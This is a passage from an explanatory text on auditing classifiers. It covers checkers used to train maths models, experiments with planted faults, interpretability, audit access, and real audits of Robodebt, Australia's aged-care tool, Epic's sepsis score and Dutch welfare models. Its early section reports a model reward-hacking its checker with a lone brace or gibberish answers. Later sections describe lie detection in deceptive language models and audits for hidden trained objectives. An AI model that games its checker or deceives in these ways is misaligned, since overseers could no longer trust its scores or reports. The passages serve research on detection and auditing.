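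Developers now use classifiers to train other AI systems. To make a language model better at mathematics, they give it problems with known answers and have it write solutions. A checker classifies each final answer as correct or incorrect, and training makes the model more likely to produce solutions like those that passed. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, compared checkers made of written rules with checkers that are language models.

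The researchers collected 8,000 answers to problems from four datasets and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to label them. On a sample of 1,000 answers, including some from a fifth dataset, its labels agreed closely with those of two people. The researchers measured precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, and recall, the share of correct answers that the checker accepts.

On answers from the strongest model, three widely used sets of written rules all had precision of at least 99%. The simplest mainly compares character strings, and its recall averaged 86% but fell to 78% on the hardest dataset. The other two can interpret mathematical notation and had recall of 86% to 95%. In one case, the rules rejected 45° because the reference answer was π/4, the same angle in radians. On a set of questions that also covered physics and finance, the best of the three accepted only 58% of the correct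 answers.

The written rules failed on forms of answer that their authors had not provided for. An author who sees that 45° was rejected can add a rule for angles, but has to do the same for every other form a correct answer might take. Recall also fell as the models got stronger, because stronger models solved problems with more complicated answers.

A language model can recognise many of these forms without a rule for each. Huang and colleagues had the rules check every answer first, then had a small language model review the ones the rules rejected. They then used different checkers to train a 7-billion-parameter model. The table gives each reviewer's recall on correct answers that the rules had rejected, and the trained model's score on separate tests after training on three sets of problems.

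| Checker | Reviewer's recall | Maths, first set | Maths, second set | General science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | – | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| Rules and an off-the-shelf model | 49% | 57.3 | – | – |
| Rules and the same model, fine-tuned | 62% | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |
| Rules and general-verifier | 86% | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |

The off-the-shelf reviewer raised the average score by 2.3 points. Huang and colleagues then tried to improve it by fine-tuning it (training it further) on about 20,000 examples of correct checking. Its precision and recall rose on the static test, a fixed set of answers like those in an ordinary held-out test. But the model trained with the fine-tuned reviewer did barely better than the rules on the first set and worse on the other two.

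After about 450 rounds of training on the first set, the model in training began to submit wrong answers that the reviewer accepted, either a single character, such as an opening brace, or long stretches of gibberish. Researchers call this reward hacking. The checker's scores kept rising, but in a sample of the same answers, GPT-4o marked fewer correct. The rules alone would have rejected a lone brace, but the combined checker sent every answer they rejected to the reviewer.

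The static test could not reveal this weakness because its answers came from models' attempts to solve the problems. During training, the checker's verdicts steered the other model towards answers that the checker misjudged, a kind of input the test did not contain. The X-ray networks that relied on hospital markers had failed for a related reason, but their new cases came from another hospital.

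Fine-tuning does not always have this effect. General-verifier, a checker that other researchers had fine-tuned, had the highest recall in the table, and Huang and colleagues saw no sign that the model in training had exploited it. They also tested xVerify, which gives a verdict without first writing out its reasoning. The larger version accepted a meaningless symbol as an answer in 0.2% of attempts, compared with 23.6% for the off-the-shelf reviewer and 29.5% for that reviewer's fine-tuned version. When they trained a model with xVerify, the checker's scores stayed very close to GPT-4o's throughout.

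The off-the-shelf reviewer was easy to fool in these attempts, but Huang and colleagues had no problems when they used it for training. They suspect that the 7-billion-parameter model they trained was too weak to discover how to fool it. If so, a reviewer that is safe for training one model may fail with a more capable one.

### Stronger checkers

Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, make a stronger case for using language models as checkers. They worked with answers such as matrices and equations, which have many equivalent forms. They collected 168 cases in which o3, a large OpenAI model, disagreed with one of the rule sets from Huang's study. People judged o3 right in 158 cases and the rules right in 10. In their training experiments, using a large model as the checker gave the best results.

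o3's 94% covers only cases where it disagreed with the rules, so it is not o3's overall accuracy. It is also a static result, like the one that misled Huang and colleagues about their fine-tuned reviewer. But o3 is much more capable than that reviewer, which had only 1.5 billion parameters, and large models are generally harder to fool. In Huang's tests, deceptive answers succeeded on average 1.2% of the time against a general-purpose model with 72 billion parameters, but 12% of the time against a model of the same size specialised in mathematics.

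Huang and colleagues recommend using written rules alone where the rules accept nearly all correct answers. Elsewhere, they recommend combining rules with a model, preferably one that gives its verdict directly. Developers who follow this advice still need to compare the checker's verdicts with an independent judge's during training, as the researchers did with GPT-4o. The checker's scores can rise because the answers are improving or because the model being trained has learned to produce wrong answers that the checker accepts.

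## Experiments on finding faults in trained classifiers

Researchers need a classifier with a known fault to measure how well an audit works. They often plant the fault themselves, for example by training a network to rely on a misleading cue, and then see whether an auditor finds it. Other experiments measure one part of an audit, such as how much a reviewer has to read or whether people notice a model's mistakes when they can read the model.

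### How much there is to read

In *Learning Auditable Classifier Models*, Krishnamoorthy (2026) counts the conditions a reviewer must read to check a whole model. A condition is a single comparison, such as "age above 60". The refrigerator alarm has one, and the three-rule list for predicting reoffending has five. For a set of decision trees, the count includes every condition on every path that can affect the result.

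Krishnamoorthy also designed a model with a low count. It has at most ten trees, and no two trees may use the same recorded fact, such as a patient's age. A single regression then sets all the weights and removes many of the terms. The table compares the model's average results over 12 mostly medical datasets with those of three other learned models. XGBoost, a widely used program, builds trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. RuleFit takes rules from an ensemble of trees and gives each rule a weight. The explainable boosting machine is a model of curves and pairs, like the one Caruana and colleagues used for pneumonia.

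| Model | Conditions in the whole model: mean (median) | Conditions per prediction: mean | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained trees | 72 (37) | 30 | 0.830 |
| RuleFit | 78 (68) | 78 | 0.831 |
| XGBoost | 1,773 (1,034) | 279 | 0.838 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 13,597 (514) | 29 | 0.853 |

A person can read 72 conditions in one sitting, but would need software to get through 1,773. The constrained model was slightly less accurate than XGBoost and the explainable boosting machine, and both differences were statistically significant.

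The last row shows how much the result depends on what counts as a condition. The explainable boosting machine stores each curve as many small steps, and each step counts as a condition. On a dataset of brain recordings with 178 inputs, the total came to 145,155. But a doctor can see from a curve that risk rises with age without reading each step.

Krishnamoorthy notes that the count doesn't measure how hard a condition is to understand. The comparison also included no reviewers, so it doesn't show how long a reviewer would need or whether they would find a fault.

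### People who can see the formula

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people notice a readable model's mistakes. In four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a model. The model was a linear regression, not a classifier, but the question is the same. For each flat, everyone in an experiment saw the same prediction. The displays differed only in whether the model used two facts about the flat or eight, and whether its formula was visible or hidden.

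The two-fact formula added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot to a fixed amount. In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price. Those who could see the two-fact formula were best at guessing the prediction. But on ordinary flats, they followed the model no more closely than people who saw the eight-fact model with its formula hidden. Following it would have made their own estimates more accurate.

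The last flat was invented, with one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model's price for it was far too high. People who could see the formula stayed closer to this price than people who could not, so they corrected the mistake less. A second experiment, with prices a tenth as high, gave the same result. For a real flat with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the two groups did not differ significantly in this way in either experiment.

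In the third experiment, participants wrote down their own price for every flat before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. It came back in the fourth, except among participants who saw a warning that the flat had an unusual combination of rooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the visible formula gave people so much to look at that they overlooked the odd flat. The effect of the warning fits this explanation, although the experiments did not measure what people paid attention to.

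These participants were members of the public asked for a price, and an auditor asked to look for faults might do better. The researchers themselves used the formula to find a fault. They saw that it put a very high value on bathrooms and chose the flats with too many bathrooms to exploit this. They point out that detailed debugging would have been harder if they had not been able to see inside the model. A readable model thus helps someone looking for a fault, but an ordinary user may still need a warning about unusual cases.

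### Explanations of image classifiers

Large networks have no formula short enough to show people, so developers often produce explanations after training. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested whether such explanations reveal a planted shortcut. In one case, they pasted a hospital tag onto every hand X-ray in the training set that came from a child who had not reached puberty. A network trained on this set learned to use the tag. In other cases, they added a striped pattern or blurred the background. They also used knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

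To confirm that a network relied on a cue, the researchers added the cue to images that the network had put in other classes. They called the network faulty if more than 85% of these images switched to the class that went with the cue, and sound if fewer than 10% switched for every cue and every class.

They then tested three kinds of explanation. A heat map marks the pixels that contributed most to a decision. A concept score estimates how much the network's decisions depend on a concept, such as a tag, that a person has named and supplied examples of. The third kind is a list of the training images that most influenced a decision.

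When an X-ray contained the tag, the heat maps of the faulty network usually marked it. Adebayo and colleagues compared each map with an ideal one that marked only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. On the hand X-rays, the maps from four methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81. But the maps of sound networks, which ignored the tag, still scored between 0.46 and 0.61, so an auditor who sees the tag marked can't be sure that the network uses it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

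Explanations are even less useful when nobody suspects the cue. If an auditor examines only X-rays without a tag, the heat maps can't highlight one, and concept scores cover only the concepts someone thought to test.

In one study, 200 people rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half of them had trained a machine-learning model. The researchers told some participants about the possible cues. The table gives the median ratings.

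| Explanation shown | Sound model, not told | Faulty model, not told | Sound model, told | Faulty model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Among people who did not know about the cues, each kind of explanation lowered the faulty model's rating from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale. A rating of 3 might make someone hesitate, but it is not a rejection. Only people who knew about the cues and had concept scores rated the faulty model below 3.

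An auditor who already suspects a particular cue can use the simpler method of adding it to some images and seeing whether the answers change. Adebayo and colleagues did this to confirm that each fault was there. The method needs only black-box access. Thinking of the cue is harder, and the explanations gave little help with that.

### Many explanations of one small network

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to describe a network's internal calculation as a short algorithm that people can follow, rather than only producing a heat map. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether the field's criteria lead to a single explanation.

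They used the exclusive-or function, which takes two inputs that are each 0 or 1 and returns "yes" if exactly one of them is 1. A light controlled by two switches often works this way, because flipping either switch changes the light. Several algorithms can calculate the function. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another checks whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is.

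An invented network shows how both can seem correct:

- h1 = max(0, x + y)
- h2 = max(0, x + y - 1)
- h3 = max(0, x - y)
- h4 = max(0, y - x)
- z = 0.5·h1 - h2 + 0.5·h3 + 0.5·h4
- answer "yes" if z is above 0.25

If someone deletes h3 and h4, the network still gives the right answer for all four possible inputs. It then uses the first algorithm, since h1 is above 0 when at least one input is 1 and h2 is above 0 only when both are. If someone deletes h1 and h2 instead, the network still answers correctly for all four inputs, but it uses the second algorithm.

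Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each and searched it with two strategies. In the first, they started with the network and looked for circuits, which are parts that still give every correct answer after the rest is deleted. They then tried to assign each unit in a circuit a logical operation, such as "and" or "or", that fits the unit's values. They found 85 circuits with an average of about 536 valid interpretations each, or 45,543 explanations in total.

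In the second strategy, the researcher starts with an algorithm and looks for units that could hold its intermediate results. To test a match, the researcher runs the network on one input, replaces the chosen units' values with their values on another input, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms. Both passed perfectly, and there were 159 ways to match them to the network's units. Most of the explanations from the two strategies were incompatible with one another.

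As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, but more than one explanation remained. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits. These are all toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large language models could differ. However, they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear should demonstrate it.

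They also consider whether the problem matters. An explanation can be useful without being the only one, if it helps people predict or control what the network does. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions.

This is a good answer as long as the explanations agree on every input that can occur. In the invented network, they agree when the inputs are 0 or 1. If a faulty sensor sent 0.5 for both inputs, the half with h1 and h2 would give z = 0.5 and answer "yes", as the whole network does. The half with h3 and h4 would give 0 and answer "no", so an auditor who had accepted the second explanation would predict the wrong answer. The two halves are like two classifiers that have the same test score but behave differently on other cases.

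Choosing the simplest explanation would not decide between the two halves of the invented network, since each has two units. Méloux and colleagues suggest the stricter requirement that an explanation also account for the parts it leaves out. Neither half would meet this requirement, because both contribute to the output.

Readable models have a milder form of this ambiguity. When Krishnamoorthy removed one measurement from a breast cancer dataset and retrained the model, a rule switched from "radius error" to "area error" but picked out exactly the same patients. Each rule fully describes what its own model does, so a reviewer would be unsure only about why the model used that measurement.

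### What access, queries and computing power add

A company may refuse to let auditors see inside its model. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, used three tasks to measure how much this would weaken an audit. They trained small networks to act as the auditor and varied how much of the audited model the auditor could see, how many queries it could use, and how large it was. The auditor's access ranged from the model's decisions, to its scores, to the values in its hidden layers, starting with the layer nearest the output.

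The first task was to estimate the gap between a classifier's average outputs for two groups of people. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers with different gaps and allowed the auditor 4 to 100 queries per estimate. For all but the smallest auditors, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. A larger auditor reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. Access to scores and hidden layers reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

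This makes sense because the gap is defined by the outputs, so the hidden layers add nothing to the calculation. An auditor could even estimate the gap without a trained network, by averaging the outputs for each group and subtracting one average from the other. Going from 4 queries to 100 makes the sampling error five times smaller, by the same 1/√n rule as for test scores.

In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes replaced the model's response to a query with its response to a different input. For the different input, Goyal and colleagues chose the one nearest to the query that had received the opposite decision with about the same confidence. The auditor had to tell the real responses from the replacements.

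They measured success with the AUROC, another name for the AUC used in the X-ray study. Here it is the chance that the auditor gives a replacement a higher suspicion score than a real response.

An auditor that saw only decisions did no better than guessing, at about 0.50, regardless of its size or how many queries it made, because a "yes" alone doesn't reveal anything about the input that produced it. Adding the model's score raised this by 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer by 0.06 and the first hidden layer by 0.05, while the middle one added almost nothing. Together these bring the average to about 0.69, which would still leave many errors. The first hidden layer probably helps because it is closest to the input. An auditor who had the model's weights could do better by running the query and comparing the answers.

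The third task was to detect lies told by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. In the training examples, a user asked whether a statement was true. The researchers labelled a reply as a lie if the model had been instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise got right. Detection from the text of the reply alone had an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.91, depending on the model. Adding the hidden layer nearest the output raised the AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each layer further from the output added 0.01 or less.

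More examples could not fully replace access to the hidden layers. Detectors given 3,000 labelled replies but no hidden layers averaged 0.90, while those given one hidden layer and only 100 replies averaged 0.92. With the most data and full access, detectors averaged 0.99.

A learned auditing tool is as exposed to distribution shift as the classifier it checks. The same detectors averaged only 0.67 on kinds of lie they had not been trained on. In one of these new kinds, a model chooses a different answer from the one it gives under neutral conditions, and the detectors did no better than guessing on such lies from two of the language models. More training examples often made the results on new lies slightly worse, and more access did too in some cases. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the detectors may have learned to recognise traces of the instruction to deceive. If so, they used a shortcut,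 like the X-ray networks that recognised the hospital.

The auditors in these tasks were one type of trained network, so another method might learn more from the same access. The paper therefore treats its results as a lower limit on what an auditor could achieve.

### Searching for an unknown behaviour

In all three tasks, the auditor knew what to look for, but auditors of language models often don't. Goyal and colleagues describe an auditing game that Samuel Marks and colleagues ran in 2025, in which teams searched a language model for a hidden objective that the researchers had trained into it. A team with the model's weights and training data found the objective, while a team that could only send queries did not. Because the successful team had both the weights and the training data, the comparison does not isolate the effect of access to the weights.

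*AuditBench* (2026) turned the search into a repeatable test. An AI agent audited a range of language models, trying to identify hidden behaviours such as a tendency to defer to users. The researchers gave the agent one extra tool at a time and counted how often it succeeded. The three best tools all got the model to produce text, without looking at its internal values. With these tools, the agent succeeded in 58.0%, 53.2% and 51.6% of runs. One of them, prefilling, writes the start of the model's reply and lets the model continue.

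No white-box tool did as well as these. On one group of models, white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% with the agent's ordinary tools to 46.9%, but on another they made almost no difference. This is compatible with Marks's result, because the team in the auditing game also had the training data, and people may use internal access in ways that an AI agent given one tool does not. Even the best tool failed in 42% of runs, which would be a high failure rate for an audit that had to clear a model for use.

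Whether access to a model's internals helps may also depend on how truthful its explanations are. *Pando* (2026) trained language models to follow a known decision tree. Some models gave truthful explanations of their decisions, some gave misleading ones and some gave none. An AI agent saw ten queries with a model's responses and had to predict that model's decisions on new inputs, with or without tools that showed the model's internal values.

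When the explanations were truthful, the agent did at least as well without the internal tools as with any of them. When the explanations were missing or misleading, it did better with some tools based on gradients, which estimate how strongly each input affects the decision. Most of the other internal tools still did not help. An auditor usually cannot tell in advance whether a model's explanations are truthful, which is a reason to ask for internal access even if it often turns out to be unnecessary.

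Small clinical models cannot output explanations of their predictions. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) used GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI language model, as the auditor. The auditor could use a calculator that returned the audited model's output for any patients it described, but it had no access to the model's weights or files. The researchers planted flaws inside the calculator and made sure that error messages and the format of the answers would not reveal them. Otherwise, the auditor might have found signs of tampering instead of detecting that the predictions were wrong.

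## What audits of systems in use have found

Auditors of systems that governments, hospitals and companies use often have to work out how a system makes its decisions before they can test it. These systems contain no faults planted for the auditors to find. The six systems below range from simple arithmetic to neural networks.

| System | Decision procedure | What the auditors could see | What happened next |
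|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, Australia | Written arithmetic | Internal documents, witnesses, individual debts | Ended in 2020 after a court ruling |
| Aged-care assessment tool, Australia | Written scoring rules, partly based on data | Documents, complaints, some details of the algorithm | Still in use, with an independent review due in 2027 |
| Epic sepsis score, United States | Logistic regression | Scores and patient records | The company revised it |
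| Welfare-fraud model, Rotterdam | 500 decision trees | The model and its training data | The city had already suspended it |
| Smart Check, Amsterdam | Readable curves | The model, its data and the results of a pilot | The city dropped it |
| Commercial face analysis | Neural networks | Outputs only | The companies released new versions |

Auditors examined most of these systems because people had complained about them or suspected a fault. The cases therefore can't show how often such systems fail, or whether written rules fail more often than learned classifiers. They do show how faults arise, what auditors needed to find them and whether finding them made any difference.

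### Robodebt and the averaging error

From 2015, Australia's Department of Human Services ran a scheme known as Robodebt to recover supposed welfare overpayments dating back as far as the 2010–11 financial year. The scheme compared the income recipients had reported each fortnight with the annual income on their tax returns. If the comparison suggested an overpayment, the department issued a debt notice without human oversight, according to The Daily Aus' *‘Crude and cruel’*.

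Entitlement depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but a tax return gives only a total for the year. The department estimated fortnightly earnings by income averaging, which divides the annual total equally among the 26 fortnights.

Suppose a person earns A$26,000 in 13 fortnights of work, then loses the job and spends the other 13 on benefit with no earnings. Averaging assigns earnings of A$1,000 to all 26 fortnights. To see the size of the resulting debt, suppose also that the benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$200. These rates are invented. For earnings of e in a fortnight, the benefit is

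max(0, 600 - 0.5 · max(0, e - 200))

| | Actual earnings | Averaged earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight on benefit | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | A$600 | A$200 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | A$7,800 | A$2,600 |

The person received A$7,800 and was entitled to all of it, but averaging creates a debt of A$5,200.

Averaging can also hide a real overpayment. Someone on benefit all year who earns A$400 every second fortnight should lose A$100 in each of those 13 fortnights, or A$1,300 in total. Their average income is A$200 a fortnight, which is too low to reduce the benefit.

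Income averaging is reliable only for people with steady earnings. *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, a Conversation article whose author wrote an expert report for the official inquiry, points out that many people on benefits don't work standard full-time hours. Students are especially likely to have uneven earnings within a tax year, because it doesn't coincide with the academic year.

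That inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, began in August 2022 under Catherine Holmes, a former judge. It concluded that averaging, as the department used it, was neither accurate nor lawful. Holmes had access that few auditors get. The government gave the commission more than 958,000 documents, and 115 witnesses gave evidence, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), which reprints her preface. In the preface, Holmes called averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology", but she was more startled by the many other ways the scheme had failed the public.

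People had found the fault years earlier. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, recounts that the scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government persisted with it until November 2019. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* adds that several oversight agencies had held inquiries and that a tribunal had rejected averaging in many cases. But the tribunal decided one person's debt at a time, so the department could lose a case and keep applying the same rule to everyone else. The commission also heard that officials had ignored serious questions and advice about whether the scheme was legal.

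Australia's Federal Court ruled the Robodebt scheme unlawful in 2019. By then the government had wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* gives the number of victims as more than 500,000. A 2020 settlement was worth A$1.2 billion, mostly in refunds and cancelled debts. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million in compensation.

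Robodebt's central rule was easy to read, and a critic could find the fault just by reading it and show it with one example. Even so, it took a court to stop the department from using the rule.

### Written rules that depart from the law

Australia's welfare system had another faulty rule, which lasted far longer than Robodebt. Austaxpolicy's *Ombudsman releases second investigation report* describes how, from about 2003 to December 2020, Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, unlawfully split people's employment income between different benefit fortnights.

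A rule can also become wrong without anyone changing it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* examines the computer system Australia uses to penalise job seekers who miss their obligations. The employment department had developed a change to the law but failed to update its own policies and processes to match. The system automatically cancelled 45 job seekers' payments under the section of the law concerned, and the department paused such cancellations in September 2024. An auditor would have had to compare the program with the changed law to find this fault, because the program still did what its programmers had intended.

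In South Africa, automated checks decide who receives a monthly grant of R370 (about US$23) for people with no income. One test of income was whether the applicant had received any bank deposit. In Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), the legal scholar Mark Gaffley points out that a deposit could be a temporary loan or money held for someone else. The rule is easy to read, but it measures income poorly.

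The number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022. The deposit test may not explain the whole fall, because new regulations had also required people to apply online. In January 2025, the High Court declared invalid the regulations that authorised the bank and database checks. The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in August 2026.

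Officials can also change a written procedure without publishing a new rule. *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* (Talbert, 2026) describes a program that US immigration officers use to assess whether to detain someone. The agency removed "release" from the recommendations the program could make, and one study estimated that this halved the number of releases. Talbert worries that the courts see only the record the software produces. In a program that guides decisions on disability benefits, for example, the official explanation never includes a line of reasoning that the software doesn't offer, so a judge has no reason to ask why an examiner didn't use it.

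### Australia's aged-care tool

Since November 2025, an algorithm has determined how much government funding older Australians receive for care at home. An assessor interviews the person and enters the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool. The algorithm then assigns one of eight funding levels, worth about A$10,700 to A$78,100 a year, and a second algorithm sets the person's priority.

The tool is a "rules-based algorithm", according to *Aged care single assessment system*, a page from Australia's national audit office (ANAO). The health department says the tool is not AI. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA nitpicks ‘AI’ v ‘algorithm’ rather than answer the question* reports that section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules 2025 sets out how the tool assigns the levels.

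However, "rules-based" describes only the algorithm's form, not the source of its numbers. The Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's talking points, in *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), describe it as "built on data from over 22,000 assessments". Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening* reports that experts also used a person's answers to estimate how much support that person would need. It would have been better to check whether people with a given set of answers did well with the care they received, but the article found no public evidence that anyone had. An auditor who asks why a particular answer leads to a particular level may therefore learn only that it fit the data or matched an expert's estimate.

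The same article argues that the tool combines 11 assessments, each with its own error, and that these errors compound. But they might partly cancel out if some assessments are too high and others too low. Without a study of the tool's final result, nobody can say how large the combined error is.

Before the tool came into use, the consulting firm Taylor Fry reviewed data from a three-month trial in 2023, which covered 22,002 assessments. Fewer than 3% of these used the tool's depression scale or either of its two incontinence scales, probably because few participants met the criteria for them. Assessors also rarely gave the memory and thinking tests during the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them to.

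Taylor Fry mainly considered whether the data were good enough to build a classification that would run alongside funding decisions. It advised running such a system for a while without directly affecting anyone's funding. Its review did not cover whether the system could replace a human decision-maker, so the review provides no support for the way the department eventually used the tool.

Guidance in May 2025 allowed assessors to accept or adjust the tool's results, according to HelloCare (2025). The manual that took effect on 1 November barred them from changing a person's ongoing funding level. They could depart from the result only to recommend certain short-term programmes or residential care.

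The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* reports that in 2026 the department gave assessors a way to reopen an assessment and amend the answers. This helps when an answer is wrong, but if the answers are right and the funding level is still too low, an assessor could raise it only by entering a false one.

By April 2026 the department had registered about 800 requests for review of assessment decisions. It had finished 181 reviews and changed the decision in 24 of them (13%), according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. HelloCare (2026) reports that requests had reached 989 by mid-June. The 13% could overstate the tool's error rate, because people who ask for a review are more likely than others to have a wrong result. It could also understate the error rate if the reviewers, too, had to accept the algorithm's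 output, since some wrong results would then have survived.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, published a report on the tool in October 2026. He found that the department had administered the tool unreasonably and that the public could not tell how an assessor's answers led to a result. He wrote that without more openness, the tool was a "technological black box". The department had published information about the funding algorithm three weeks earlier, but the Ombudsman said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use that information to reproduce people's results, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026).

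Reproducing results is a good test of whether a published rule is complete. If an expert applies the rule to a person's answers and gets a different level from the department's, either the expert has made a mistake or the published rule is not the one in use. A department can prevent secrecy of this kind by publishing everything needed for the calculation. Publishing a network's weights would also let an expert reproduce its results, but the expert might still be unable to explain them.

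The department argued that aged-care funding is limited and that a standard method distributes it consistently and fairly. A fixed rule does treat identical answers identically, which a group of assessors may not. But two people with different needs can give the same answers and so receive the same funding. The department also pointed to its trials and to more than 200,000 assessments completed in 2024–25, which had led to changes in the algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier laws.

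The investigation by the Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, supports strong conclusions about secrecy and poor administration. It provides little evidence about accuracy, because it did not test whether the funding levels were clinically right or measure how often they were wrong. Anderson also said that the department had failed to understand important parts of its own legal rules for the tool and might still not understand them, according to Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*.

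One of his ten recommendations was a law that would let officials replace clinically inappropriate results, but the department only noted it. The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027 and to publish an independent review of both algorithms in the first half of that year. A Senate committee has since called for an immediate change in the law, according to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*.

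### A sepsis score that missed most cases

Epic, a medical-records software company, supplied hundreds of US hospitals with a score meant to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The score came from a logistic regression trained on about 405,000 patient encounters. Such a formula can be short enough to read, but Epic, like the maker of COMPAS, treated it as proprietary.

Andrew Wong and colleagues tested the score in 2021 on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. They didn't need the formula, because they had the scores and could check the medical records to see who developed sepsis. At the alert threshold they examined, the results were:

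| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The score missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, and only 12% of its alerts were for patients who had it. Its accuracy was about 80%, but a score that never gave an alert would have been right for 93% of these stays. Its AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

Timing accounts for some of the apparent success of such scores. Fahad Kamran and colleagues re-examined the Epic score in 2024, using about 77,000 hospital stays. The AUC was 0.87 when they counted predictions from the whole stay. It fell to 0.62 when they used only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.53 when they used only those made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. A doctor who orders a blood culture already suspects an infection, and the patient's record contains signs of that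 suspicion. A model can score well by detecting those signs, but its predictions then add little to what the doctor already knows.

This resembles leakage, in which an input reveals the answer. A test that ignores when each prediction was made would miss it, even on patients the model had not seen. Epic revised the score in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it.

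### Welfare models in Rotterdam and Amsterdam

From 2017 to 2021, the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a learned model to help choose which welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. It combined 500 decision trees and used 315 facts about each person. Its training data covered 12,707 people the city had already investigated.

The news organisations Lighthouse Reports and WIRED published an audit of the model in 2023. They had obtained the model and its training data, which is unusual for journalists, so they could run the model on an invented person, change one fact and see how the risk score moved. Being a woman, having children and having trouble with Dutch could each raise a person's score.

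A short formula would have had one weight for each of these facts, and the journalists could have read each fact's effect from its weight. With 500 trees, the effect of a fact can depend on everything else about the person, so they had to run the model on many cases. Black-box access would have been enough for this part of the audit, but it would not have let them see the training data. Those data matter because the labels covered only people whom the city had chosen to investigate. As with the pneumonia records, which showed deaths only among treated patients, the journalists could not tell from the data what would have happened under a different policy.

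Rotterdam suspended the model in 2021, after its own audit office criticised it. The journalists' audit came after the suspension and explained the faults in more detail.

Amsterdam tried to avoid these problems with Smart Check, which selected welfare applications for further investigation. It was an explainable boosting machine, the type of model made of readable curves, and used 15 facts about each applicant, leaving out nationality, gender and age. In an early test, it still wrongly flagged people with a non-Dutch nationality more often than Dutch people. The city corrected this by changing the weights of the training examples.

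The city then tested the corrected model in 2023 on about 1,600 real applications. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants and women more often than others, the reverse of its earlier error. The city dropped the project. In 2025, MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw published a joint investigation of the model and its results.

A reader could see from the curves how each fact affected an applicant's score, but not how often the model would be wrong about women or Dutch citizens. Those error rates depend on who applies and on which facts tend to occur together in each group. To measure them, the city needed to know which group each applicant belonged to and what an investigation had found. The pilot could provide both, though some of the differences between groups may have been due to chance.

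Smart Check is the only one of the six systems that its owner tested for bias before deciding whether to adopt it. The pilot kept a faulty model out of regular use, which counts as a success for the audit even though the project failed.

### Face analysis tested from the outside

None of the systems discussed so far was a neural network. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru audited commercial programs from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii that classify a photographed face as male or female. IBM and Megvii said their programs used deep learning, meaning neural networks with many layers, while Microsoft was less specific about its method.

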